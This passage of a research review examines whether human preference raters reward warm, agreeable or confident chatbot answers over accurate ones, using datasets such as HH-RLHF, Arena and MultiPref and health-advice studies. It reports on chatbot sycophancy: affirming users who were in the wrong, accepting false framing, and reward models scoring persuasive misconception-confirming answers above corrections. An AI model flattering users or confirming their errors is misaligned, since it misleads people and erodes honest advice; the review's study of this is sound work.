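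"Flatter" is also too broad a word for the evidence. The grader doesn't count compliments on the user's question, so these results can't show whether raters like compliments. The gaps are raw figures, not adjusted for length, tone or the strength of the competing models. If agreeable responses are also warmer, some of the preference for agreement could be a preference for warmth.

### Preferred answers to requests for advice

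Many requests for advice contain no claim that a grader could check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, start instead from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image that a person wants others to uphold. A response can protect face by affirming the person, or by avoiding anything that would impose on them or correct them. They define five ways of doing this:

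- emotional validation, which reassures and empathises without criticism
- moral endorsement, which tells users they were in the right when other people think they were wrong
- indirect language, which hedges and suggests instead of telling
- indirect action, which recommends ways of coping rather than changing the situation
- accepting framing, which leaves the question's assumptions unchallenged.

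Cheng and colleagues note that emotional validation and indirect language are matters of wording, while the other three concern what the response recommends or endorses. If someone who was nearly hit by a car while longboarding asks how to become more fearless, a kind answer might still explain that fear helps keep them safe, while one that accepts the framing would go straight to tips for fearlessness.

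Chatbots validate emotions and accept the user's framing more often than people do. Across eight models and 3,027 open-ended questions, an LLM judge found emotional validation in 76% of chatbot answers and 22% of human ones, and acceptance of the user's framing in 90% and 60%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) rescored the human answers with the same rubrics and found similar rates, 19% for validation and 63% for framing.

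To test whether preference labels encourage this, Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and dispreferred responses to 1,404 advice queries from three datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to suggest indirect action or accept the user's framing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the published version, which covers four datasets, also found more social sycophancy in the preferred responses, though the differences were small.

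For advice, then, raters seem to care more about wording than substance, roughly the reverse of the pattern for claims in HH-RLHF. This is the best evidence in any of these datasets that raters reward supportive wording for its own sake, but it has two weaknesses. First, if most responses on both sides accept the user's framing, as most chatbot answers do, few pairs differ on it and the comparison could miss a real preference for accepting it. Second, the definition of emotional validation combines empathy and reassurance with the absence of criticism, so raters who preferred such responses may have liked the sympathy or the lack of criticism.

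The preference for indirect language also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that Arena's voters favour confident responses. The difference in setting may explain this. Someone asking for a spreadsheet formula wants a definite answer, while someone asking about their marriage may prefer suggestions to orders.

### Advice that takes the asker's side

Experiments can separate warmth from agreement, which these datasets combine. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read one reply, which either affirmed what they had done or agreed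 with the Reddit users. They then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

The first of these experiments, with 804 people, also varied tone. Half of the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like, and each style came in affirming and non-affirming versions. This is nearly the four-version design that fully separates tone from correctness, with Reddit users' verdict as a proxy for the correct answer.

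Affirmation raised participants' sense of being right by about 62% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 28%. The style of the reply had no significant effect on either outcome, alone or in combination with affirmation. In the second experiment, with 801 people, believing that a person rather than an AI had written the reply made no significant difference to either outcome.

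In the third experiment, 800 people each used a live chat to describe a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to the affirming model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were smaller than with the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people already have firm views about their own quarrels.

In all three experiments, participants rated the affirming responses as higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues report that these effects remained after they controlled for the reply's style. Agreement therefore doesn't need a warm tone to please people, who like being told they did nothing wrong even when the reply sounds like a machine.

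The finding that style had no effect is easier to overinterpret. It concerns what people concluded about the conflict, and a friendly tone could make them like a reply more without changing their conclusions. The warm style also included informality and a human-like manner, which some raters dislike, so its parts may have offset each other.

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that the affirming replies also differed in content: they were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Participants may have liked being told they were right, or they may just have liked avoiding the discomfort of thinking about the other person's side.

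These ratings are also not preference labels, because each participant read a single reply or chatted with a single model instead of choosing between two responses. Every participant was either in the conflict or imagining that they were. A crowdworker comparing two replies about someone else's quarrel might notice that one ignores the other person's side. The Reddit users who judged the original posts were also outsiders, and they thought the poster was in the wrong.

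### Holding agreement still

No analysis of an existing dataset has yet varied tone while keeping agreement fixed, as the first of those experiments did. Sharma and colleagues' regression comes closest because it estimates the effects of friendliness and agreement together, but its adjustment for agreement is only as accurate as GPT-4's labels. The Meta grader ignores tone but does not hold it constant, and Cheng and colleagues' measure of emotional validation includes some warmth and some agreement.

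A better test could use existing pairs. In about 7,150 pairs from HH-RLHF and 6,600 from Arena, the Meta grader gave both responses the same agreeability score. A second judge could mark the warmer response in each pair, and counting how often raters preferred it would show whether they favour warmth when both responses agree with the user equally. Even if only a third of those pairs differed in warmth, that would be enough to detect a win rate as low as 53%. The pairs would still need matching for length and accuracy, and equal scores from the grader would have to reflect equal agreement.

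## Will raters choose a pleasant wrong answer over a plain correct one?

Some raters will, particularly when they can't tell which answer is correct. But in most of the experiments the wrong answer was agreeable or confident, which is different from being kind. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) varied warmth directly, but it measured whether people accepted a chatbot's answer, not which of two answers they preferred.

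### Confirming a misconception

Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions to test whether raters prefer agreement to accuracy. Examples included that sound can travel through a vacuum and that brown sugar is healthier than white. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. An Anthropic model wrote one paragraph arguing persuasively for the misconception and another explaining why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers chose between the paragraphs in each pair, making 1,330 choices in total. The researchers asked the crowdworkers not to look anything up.

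The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, another Anthropic model, assigned to each statement being true. The most precise figures are for Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on human labels. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the misleading paragraph above the full correction 45% of the time. When the correction was a single sentence such as "I don't think that's right", the misleading paragraph scored higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a reward model that had only learned to prefer detailed answers would produce much the same result.

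The comparison also favored the wrong answers. Each misleading paragraph was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a different reward model, and the researchers describe no such selection for the corrections. On the other hand, the crowdworkers were judging responses to somebody else's belief, and a person who held the misconception might have been more pleased to see it confirmed.

A few of the "wrong" answers may have been right. The second-hardest group includes the claim that daylight saving time leads to more heart attacks and car crashes because people lose sleep, and some evidence supports this. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions in their dataset may be true, and they call the dataset a proof of concept.

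Claude 2's reward model also picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to mislead. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks still supported the false claim. A perfect judge, which always chose a truthful answer when there was one, would have reduced that to about 25%.

All of this concerns agreement. The instructions for the misleading paragraphs called for convincing arguments and included nothing about kindness, so a crowdworker may have chosen one because they believed it.

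### Confidence and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident manner makes errors harder to notice. They asked five models to write product descriptions, news summaries and answers to how-to questions. They added hidden instructions to respond either in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively, as if the model knew the topic well. Other instructions varied how complex the language was, and a baseline had no such instruction.

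One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, and a separate group rated its overall quality. The researchers then checked 300 of the 1,500 responses themselves. These are the shares of responses in which each side found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
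| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues asked the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the crowdworkers still found less than a third as many errors in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones. The researchers found about twice as many in the assertive responses. The cautious responses probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

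The researchers' own figures are rough. With 300 responses spread over five instructions, 12.5% and 24.6% would be about 6 errors in 48 responses and 14 in 57, a gap that chance could produce. The evidence that crowdworkers missed errors in the assertive responses is stronger, because the 2.2% they reported is far below any plausible estimate of the true rate.

Assertive responses also got higher marks. Across all responses, assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, although this may be partly because good answers sound more assertive.

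Hosking and colleagues did not fully separate assertiveness from warmth. When asked how to make sloe gin, the assertive version of Llama 2 (a Meta model) called it a classic, delicious drink and said it was delighted to help, while the cautious version warned that someone might get hurt. The sentiment score they used as a rough proxy for assertiveness also changed with the instructions. Some of the crowdworkers' leniency could therefore be a response to the cheerful tone.

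In the same study, crowdworkers who had just marked errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who had rated only quality. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that being asked about particular errors made people weigh them more. Priming may have played a part, but the comparison exaggerates its effect because the first group's scores were compared with their own error marks and the second group's with somebody else's. Someone who wrongly believes that a response contains an error will lower their own score but not anyone else's, so the first correlation would be higher even without priming.

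### The price of an error on Arena

Voters on Arena do penalise errors, but mainly serious ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rate 5,240 pairs of Arena responses on 29 properties, including three levels of error. They then estimated how much each property affected the vote with the others held equal, and did the same for GPT-4-Turbo's own choices. These are the average chances that a response is preferred when it has fewer errors of a given kind:

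| The response with fewer... | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| minor errors | 49% | 50% |
| moderate errors | 52% | 58% |
| severe errors | 63% | 76% |

Raters would still prefer a response with more severe errors to an otherwise similar one about 37% of the time. Avoiding moderate errors helped a response about as much as friendliness did, before any controls, in the 2024 Arena sample.

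The gap between people and GPT-4-Turbo is probably smaller than it looks. GPT-4-Turbo both labelled the errors and made the choices, so it was likely to recognise the same errors both times, while a voter could easily miss them. Its labels were also imperfect (four of the researchers agreed with about 85% of the errors it detected), and random mistakes in the labels would pull the human figures towards 50%.

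In the 388 conversations where the user expressed a subjective stance, voters rewarded supporting that stance more than any other property, and admitting limits least. Admitting limits was also among the three least rewarded properties in the other eight groups of prompts that Li, Zhou and colleagues highlight. A response that admits its limits often fails to answer the question, so voters may not be objecting to the humility itself.

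Friendliness stands out in one group of prompts, those involving small talk and value judgements. There, human voters most rewarded length, friendliness and freedom from severe errors, in that order. Politeness and correcting the user's mistakes were both in the bottom three. Voters gave friendliness more weight than accuracy in this group, but the result comes from about 400 conversations, and a factual error usually matters less in small talk than in medical advice. When users' messages contained a mistake or bias, GPT-4-Turbo as a judge rewarded correcting it more than any other property, while correction wasn't in the human voters' top three.

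### The same answer in a warmer style

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult trivia questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was correct half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further or search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Half the participants had a neutral chatbot and half a warm one. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. Every rewrite opened with "Amazing question!", added emotional words and emojis, and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. This table shows how much the warm style affected people's willingness to accept the chatbot's answer. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if warmth had no effect:

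| Chatbot's answer | Effect of warmth (log odds) | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.72 | 2.05 | 0.030 |
| Correct | 0.66 | 1.93 | 0.057 |
| All answers | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.077 |

An odds ratio of 2.05 is large. It would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 67%.

The estimated effect of warmth is nearly as large for correct answers as for wrong ones, and the difference between their p-values (0.057 and 0.030) means very little. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers because it is the only one below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the results more naturally suggest that warmth makes people slightly more willing to accept whatever the chatbot tells them, right or wrong. Even that is uncertain, because the p-value for all answers together is 0.077.

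Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. This is compatible with the first result because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

The warm style also didn't significantly affect whether people sent the chatbot further messages, consulted another AI source or opened ordinary websites. If warmth did raise acceptance, there's no sign that it did so by discouraging people from checking. It may have worked through trust, but the analysis would partly hide this. The researchers controlled for each person's trust in chatbots but measured it only after the task, so the estimate would exclude the effect of any trust the warm chatbot had added.

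The difference in warmth was fairly small. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral one seemed rather friendly. The rewrites also combined friendliness with praise for the question, and either could have affected the results.

In Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiment on personal conflicts, a warm style didn't significantly change how right people felt they were. Perhaps style matters more for an obscure fact about dolphins than for a quarrel people already have a view on.

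In both experiments, people saw only one answer at a time. If one answer about a changing mole recommends an appointment this week and another recommends waiting until spring, a rater who compares them can see the contradiction and has a reason to think harder. That may be why Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually chose the correction even without looking anything up.

### Health advice

Health advice is the obvious place to test reassurance, because a comforting error there can do harm. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The advice was accurate in ten and inaccurate in five, and was worded either confidently or tentatively.

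Inaccurate advice lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale, while confident wording made little difference. But between 11% and 36% of people, depending on the advice, agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate. 27% thought the wrong advice about chest pain was accurate and 31% were neutral, so fewer than half rejected it.

This seems to conflict with Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers were much too lenient with confident responses, but the contrast in tone may have been too weak to have an effect, because Denecke and Gabarron's participants generally found the chatbot confident however it phrased its advice. The exchanges also differed in several ways at once, and everyone saw them in the same order. Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without a clinician. The study varied confidence rather than kindness, so we can't tell from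 it whether people would forgive a mistake in a kind reply.

Empathy doesn't always make a health chatbot more pleasant. In a pilot for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people tried versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot. They gave the version without empathy higher median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction, and the empathetic version a higher median rating for ease of use. The empathetic chatbot expressed empathy in every message and wrote longer replies, which may have become tiresome. These results are tentative because the study was a pilot.

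### Why tone might change judgements of content

Someone who can't check a fact has to judge it by something else, such as whether the speaker seems confident or caring. These cues are reasonable in ordinary life, because a doctor who speaks with assurance has often seen the problem before, and one who listens carefully may be less likely to miss something. But one line of hidden instructions can change a chatbot's manner without adding any knowledge. In Hosking and colleagues' study, assertive responses sounded better informed but, if anything, contained more errors.

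The halo effect is a different explanation because it doesn't require the rater to reason about cues. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson demonstrated it in 1977 with two filmed interviews of the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who watched the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who watched the cold one found them irritating, although his looks and accent were the same in both.

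The students also denied that liking or disliking him had influenced these ratings. Some who saw the cold version believed instead that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. If raters of chatbots have as little insight into their own judgements, asking them whether a kind tone swayed them won't reveal much. The comparison is limited, though, because the appeal of an accent is a matter of taste, whereas a claim about melanoma is true or false, and a rater who knows the answer can rely on that knowledge rather than on a general impression.

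Hosking and colleagues found something similar in ratings of chatbots. As an attention check, they sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but they should have been no less factual than the others. The crowdworkers marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the other judgements. The same process could make a kind response seem more accurate, but this check didn't vary tone.

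*Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of a system that helps clinicians make decisions. Both used the same prediction model and the same underlying explanations, but one sensed the user's emotions and adapted how it delivered the explanation. Participants rated that version as clearer, more reliable and more trustworthy. It may well have been clearer, but it is harder to see how it could have been more reliable with the same prediction model. Sorin and Klang warn that empathy could also make wrong advice harder to reject, but the experiment didn't test this.

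Other impressions can also affect how warm a response seems. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, people rated replies to patients as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, whether or not one had. This may not be a halo effect, since some people think only a person can be empathic. But it shows that judgements of warmth depend on more than the words, so warmth ratings may partly measure what people think of the source.

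In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people chatted with a friendly AI for five days and also spent a period keeping a journal. They rated AI as considerably more empathic after the chats than after the journaling (by 0.74 standard deviations), but their trust in chatbots barely differed (0.08). Because the study compared the chats with a journal rather than a plainer chatbot, it can't isolate the effect of warmth, but it does count against the idea that people automatically trust whatever seems to understand them.

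### When the true answer is uncertain

Reassurance and confidence often go together, and expressing doubt weakens both. "This is nothing to be afraid of" comforts someone because it expresses no doubt, while "It's probably fine" is less comforting, and a frightened person may hear only the "probably". When nobody yet knows the answer, an honest response has to be less comforting than a confident one.

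Confidence and comfort can still vary separately. Here are four things a chatbot could tell the person with the changing mole:

| | Comforting | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | "This is harmless." | "This is skin cancer." |
| Hedged | "This is probably harmless, but have it checked this week." | "This could be skin cancer, so have it checked this week." |

Without an examination, only the two hedged answers are defensible, and both give the same advice. Hosking and colleagues' experiment compared confident answers with hedged ones, but a test of reassurance would have to compare comforting answers with worrying ones.

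Existing evidence suggests that the confident, comforting answer would do well. Arena's voters dislike admissions of limits, and in HUMAINE the better-calibrated response was slightly less likely to win. People who judged the answer later, knowing the outcome, would often favour it too. Suppose that one changed mole in twenty turns out to be melanoma (an invented figure). "This is harmless" would be true 19 times out of 20, and most people who received it would remember the chatbot as both kind and correct, but the person with melanoma might have lost months of treatment.

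A warm style can also add hedges that soften advice, such as "You might want to see a doctor at some point." This is gentler than "Book an appointment this week" but less useful. A hedge like "I can't tell whether this is melanoma" is less soothing, but it truthfully expresses doubt about a fact. An LLM judge that counts both as hedging would confuse politeness with honesty about uncertainty, and raters may like softened advice but dislike expressions of doubt. This could also help explain why indirect language does well in personal advice but not on Arena.

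The two hedged answers in the table would test reassurance fairly because they give the same advice but differ in comfort. Raters who chose the more comforting one would be rewarding kindness without giving up accuracy. If they also chose "This is harmless" over "This could be skin cancer, so have it checked this week", they would be favoring reassurance that nobody could support.

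## Are experts less swayed, and how much do raters differ?

Experts seem slightly less swayed by length and formatting than other raters, but they still favour polite and empathetic responses. The best direct evidence comes from MultiPref, a public dataset in which two experts and two non-experts labelled each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. Studies of doctors are harder to interpret, because doctors often rate a chatbot's answers higher than a doctor's for both empathy and quality, and either rating may affect the other.

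### Two experts and two non-experts per pair

Findeis and colleagues divided MultiPref's labels into two expert sets and two non-expert sets, each with one label per pair. They then measured how strongly each set favoured the traits their LLM judge had identified, and did the same for labels from GPT-4-Turbo. These are three of the traits on which the sets differed most, with the strength for each set:

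| The response that... | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

Experts and non-experts favoured the same traits, but experts favoured them less strongly. Experts chose the longer response about 66% of the time, compared with about 69% for non-experts. The two sets within each group never differed by more than 0.02, so the difference in length preference between experts and non-experts is unlikely to be due to chance.

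Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. Alternatively, the experts' labels may be noisier. If 15% of a group's labels were random, that group's strength for every trait would fall by 15%. The experts' strengths are lower by about 16% for length, 12% for formatting and 16% for formal language, roughly what extra noise would produce. But experts who paid more attention to accuracy could produce the same pattern, because choices based on accuracy look random when we measure only formatting. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know which group picked the more accurate response more often.

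How raters qualified as experts also matters, but Findeis and colleagues use MultiPref's division without defining it. The dataset's prompts come from general collections, including conversations from Arena and Anthropic, so a rater's expertise may not have covered every question they judged.

### Tone in MultiPref

Findeis and colleagues give separate expert and non-expert figures only for the traits with the largest gaps, and friendliness, politeness and enthusiasm are not among them. None of the gaps exceeds 0.08, even with GPT-4-Turbo included, so the two groups can't differ by more than that on tone. For all the human raters together, the strengths and win rates are below, with win rates from PRISM and the 2024 Arena sample for comparison. The win rates follow from the published kappas:

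| The response that is... | MultiPref strength | MultiPref win rate | PRISM win rate | Arena win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more polite | 0.14 | 71% | 63% | 51% |
| friendlier | 0.12 | 71% | 62% | 53% |
| more empathetic | 0.10 | 73% | 64% | 54% |
| more enthusiastic | 0.09 | 73% | 56% | 59% |
| more verbose | 0.34 | 68% | 64% | 58% |
| more factually correct | 0.07 | 76% | 76% | 68% |

If the experts' preference for politeness were about 15% weaker than the non-experts', as it is for the other traits, experts would choose the politer response about 69% of the time and non-experts about 72%. In a smaller analysis of 1,000 pairs in the same paper, which covers only experts, their labels had a strength of 0.15 for empathy and 0.12 for politeness, compared with 0.23 for length. The empathy and politeness results are well above zero, although the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with people less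 often than the usual judge did.

These associations with tone are much stronger than Arena's, but they don't show that MultiPref's raters chose mostly by tone. The figures don't adjust for length or for which model wrote the response, and in MultiPref having more of almost any feature was associated with winning. The response with more humour won 73% of the time, the one with more references 72%, and the one with more rhetorical questions 70%. In many pairs, one response was probably fuller and better overall, and friendlier as well, which is a more likely explanation than raters having a separate preference for each feature.

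That explanation fits PRISM less well, where friendliness and empathy helped but humour and rhetorical questions didn't. PRISM's participants seem to have liked some warmth as well as courtesy and formality, although better models could still explain part of this.

MultiPref's raters also favored mistaken agreement much less than Arena's voters did. When the judge thought that only one response agreed with the user despite being factually wrong, that response won about 65% of the time on Arena and about 32% of the time in MultiPref. Unlike Arena's voters, MultiPref's raters were judging responses to other people's prompts, which may have made them stricter about mistakes. But PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, and their figure was 46%, so who wrote the prompt can't fully explain the difference. Such pairs make up only 2% to 5% of each dataset, and the judge is not very good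 at assessing correctness.

Whether a rater asked the question may therefore matter more for training data than whether the rater is an expert. Nobody has tested this by giving the same pairs of responses to the people who asked the questions, other non-experts, and experts.

### Health professionals and ChatGPT

The best-known study of health professionals is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), from the early months of ChatGPT. The researchers randomly selected 195 questions from a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public. ChatGPT answered the same questions, and three licensed health professionals compared each physician's answer with ChatGPT's.

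The professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated the information in 78.5% of its answers as good or very good, compared with 22.1% for the physicians. They rated about 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with about 5% of the physicians'. Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, put the average gap in empathy at 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

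This result is hard to interpret because the chatbot's answers were much longer, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52. Physicians who answer strangers unpaid in their spare time have little reason to add a sympathetic opening or a second paragraph of explanation. The evaluators may have been responding to kindness, to detail, or to a sense that more effort had gone into one answer. They also rated the quality of the information in general, which is not quite the same as its correctness.

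The study shows that professional training doesn't make people prefer a terse answer, even when a fellow professional wrote it, but it doesn't show that a warm tone sways experts.

Laypeople also rated the chatbot's answers as more empathetic than the physicians', though by a smaller margin than health professionals did. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, 1,454 online participants each read one answer to one of 65 of the original questions while imagining that they were the patient. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60, a gap of 0.65 points. Averages elsewhere in the paper, for groups told different things about who wrote the answer, imply a gap of about one point, and it isn't clear why. Both gaps are smaller than the 1.5 points from the health professionals.

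The professionals saw the two answers together, which makes a contrast in tone hard to miss, while each layperson saw only one. The result therefore doesn't mean that professionals are more easily swayed by tone. Preference labels also come from direct comparisons, so ratings of single responses may understate how much tone affects those labels.

The laypeople's ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern as empathy. This could be a halo effect, but the answers also differed a great deal in substance. Eleven research assistants, who didn't know who had written what, scored each answer for particular elements. These are some of the differences, in standard deviations, where a positive number means that the chatbot's answers had more:

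| Element | Difference |
|---|---|
| Personalised, active listening | 1.57 |
| Encouragement to follow up | 1.44 |
| Clear structure | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 1.28 |
| Validation of emotion or expression of concern | 0.79 |
| Praise for seeking help | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 0.44 |
| Impression of being hurried | −1.82 |

The answers differed most in how hurried they seemed. The chatbot offered more validation, praise and reassurance, but the gaps in medical information and structure were larger. Raters who scored its answers higher for quality had good reasons unrelated to kindness.

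### Do accuracy and empathy ratings rise together?

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, a 2024 study, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers to ordinary health questions alongside answers from experienced physicians on a web forum. They gave ChatGPT higher marks for empathy, usefulness and correctness, and found potentially harmful advice in fewer of its answers. The pattern held in every specialty tested. It also did not depend on the rater's experience, though more experienced physicians might have favored ChatGPT less if expertise protects people from being swayed by tone. But if ChatGPT's answers really were more accurate, the raters' preference for them was not a mistake that more experience would have corrected.

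In most studies of this kind, raters find chatbots more empathetic than physicians. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, combined ratings from patients, clinicians and third parties and estimated the difference at about one standard deviation. Raters found chatbots at least as empathetic as physicians in every study but one.

Their advantage in accuracy is much less dependable. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) used questions about drug treatment that healthcare professionals, mostly physicians, had submitted. Evaluators rated the information in ChatGPT's answers well below that in physicians' answers, and found ChatGPT's three to eight times as likely to contain factual errors. The questions were complex, and evaluators had to know the subject to notice the errors.

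Patients can draw a similar distinction. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, also from 2025, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. For messages asking for general information, the panel gave the chatbot and the physicians the same median empathy score and trusted their replies to a similar degree. For messages about medical decisions, the panel rated 49% of the chatbot's replies as slightly trustworthy or not trustworthy, compared with 7% of the physicians'. The panel also found the chatbot's replies less complete, and patients may notice missing information more easily than an error.

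These studies count against a strong halo effect. If a caring manner were enough to make an answer seem accurate, chatbots should have scored well on the drug questions and on treatment decisions too. A weaker effect could still exist, because each study compares answers from different authors, so content and tone change together. A kind manner might have raised the accuracy scores a little without hiding the worst failures.

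Chatbots also differ in warmth. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, a 2024 study of questions from autistic patients in China, ChatGPT averaged 3.64 out of 5 for empathy, the physicians 3.13, and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 3.11. Whether people prefer AI answers for their empathy may therefore depend on which AI wrote them.

A cleaner test would have clinicians rate the accuracy of correct and incorrect advice, each written in a warm and a plain version. If the advice were about a changing mole, the test could show whether tone sways dermatologists less than it sways family doctors or the public.

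### What makes a reply seem empathic

Lee and colleagues dealt with the length problem by limiting every reply to 100 to 150 words. They chose 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work, and asked a research assistant with training in psychology to write a reply to each that would make the poster feel better. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral replied to the same posts, and GPT-4 Turbo also wrote versions with deliberately high and low empathy. Just over 190 people rated the replies without knowing who had written them.

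The raters consistently found the models' replies more empathic than the human ones, so length alone doesn't explain why chatbots seem empathic. But there was only one human writer, and the other models followed the word limit less reliably than GPT-4 Turbo. A larger study of 120 posts compared only the models. The models differed recognisably in punctuation, emojis and word choice, so raters who prefer a particular style of sympathy may in effect be favouring one company's model.

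The example replies show how closely empathy and content are connected. When someone asks how to cheer up a colleague after a breakup, GPT-4 Turbo's high-empathy version opens with "I can sense the deep concern and care you have for your coworker" and recommends a heartfelt gesture, without naming one. The low-empathy version makes a concrete suggestion, buying her a coffee, but adds that the user shouldn't get too involved. Its reassurance that "she'll be fine" comes across as dismissive. Reassurance seems to need some acknowledgement of the problem first to sound kind.

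In the coded answers from the Reddit medical forum, laypeople's empathy ratings seemed to reflect more than individual words. Two groups of features predicted their ratings of the chatbot's answers: validation, reassurance, praise, attentive listening and similar qualities in one, and an unhurried manner and collaborative language in the other. For the physicians' answers, a group that included clear structure and encouragement to follow up also predicted empathy ratings. A well-organised answer can apparently seem caring because it suggests that the writer made an effort.

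These features explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings for the physicians' answers but only 22% for the chatbot's. The chatbot's answers may have been too alike for small differences in wording to matter much. If so, adding a sympathetic sentence may do little to win over raters when a reply is already sympathetic, but could do a lot when it is curt.

### When the purpose calls for bluntness

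The tone raters prefer also depends on what they think a message is for. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) used short scenarios in which one person gives feedback on another's performance, such as a presentation. The speaker privately rates the performance from zero to three hearts. Depending on the version, the speaker wants to be informative, kind or both, or has no stated goal.

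A group of 156 people wrote short feedback for these scenarios, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Another 156 people then chose between pairs of responses. Some pairs set a human response against a model's. Others set feedback written for the speaker's actual goal against feedback written for a different one, or feedback that fitted the speaker's opinion of the performance against feedback that didn't. These are the shares of choices, where 50% would be chance:

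| Evaluators preferred... | Share |
|---|---|
| the model's response to the human one | 66% |
| human feedback that fitted the goal | 66% |
| model feedback that fitted the goal | 75% |
| human feedback that fitted the speaker's opinion | 71% |
| model feedback that fitted the speaker's opinion | 76% |

The evaluators usually preferred wording that suited the speaker's goal, so a simple liking for kind wording doesn't explain their choices. They also preferred feedback that fitted the speaker's real opinion, so they didn't just reward praise. These figures are averages over all the goals, and the preference for suitable wording could be weaker when the goal is to inform.

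The models' lead over the human writers also depended on the speaker's goal, ranging from about 58% when there was no stated goal to about 72% when the speaker wanted to be informative. This is surprising because, in an earlier multiple-choice experiment, Zhao and Hawkins found that models sometimes softened criticism even when the goal was only to inform. Evaluators may like a little softening in blunt feedback, or the models' responses may have been better written.

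Zhao and Hawkins also distinguish positive politeness, which builds rapport (for instance, through compliments and interest in the other person), from negative politeness, which avoids imposing (for instance, through hedges and indirect suggestions). The models relied heavily on negative politeness, even where people would have tried to build rapport. Only positive politeness is close to warmth, so a judge that scores politeness as one quality could give the same score to a friendly compliment and a distant, heavily hedged sentence. This may be one reason findings about politeness and friendliness don't always match.

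The evaluators were judging what one person might say to another, and they knew the speaker's goal. A rater comparing chatbot answers usually has to guess what the answer should accomplish. Two raters could agree on what makes a good comforting message and a good informative one, but still choose different answers about the mole because one thinks the user needs comfort and the other thinks the user needs instructions.

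### Empathetic raters and demographic groups

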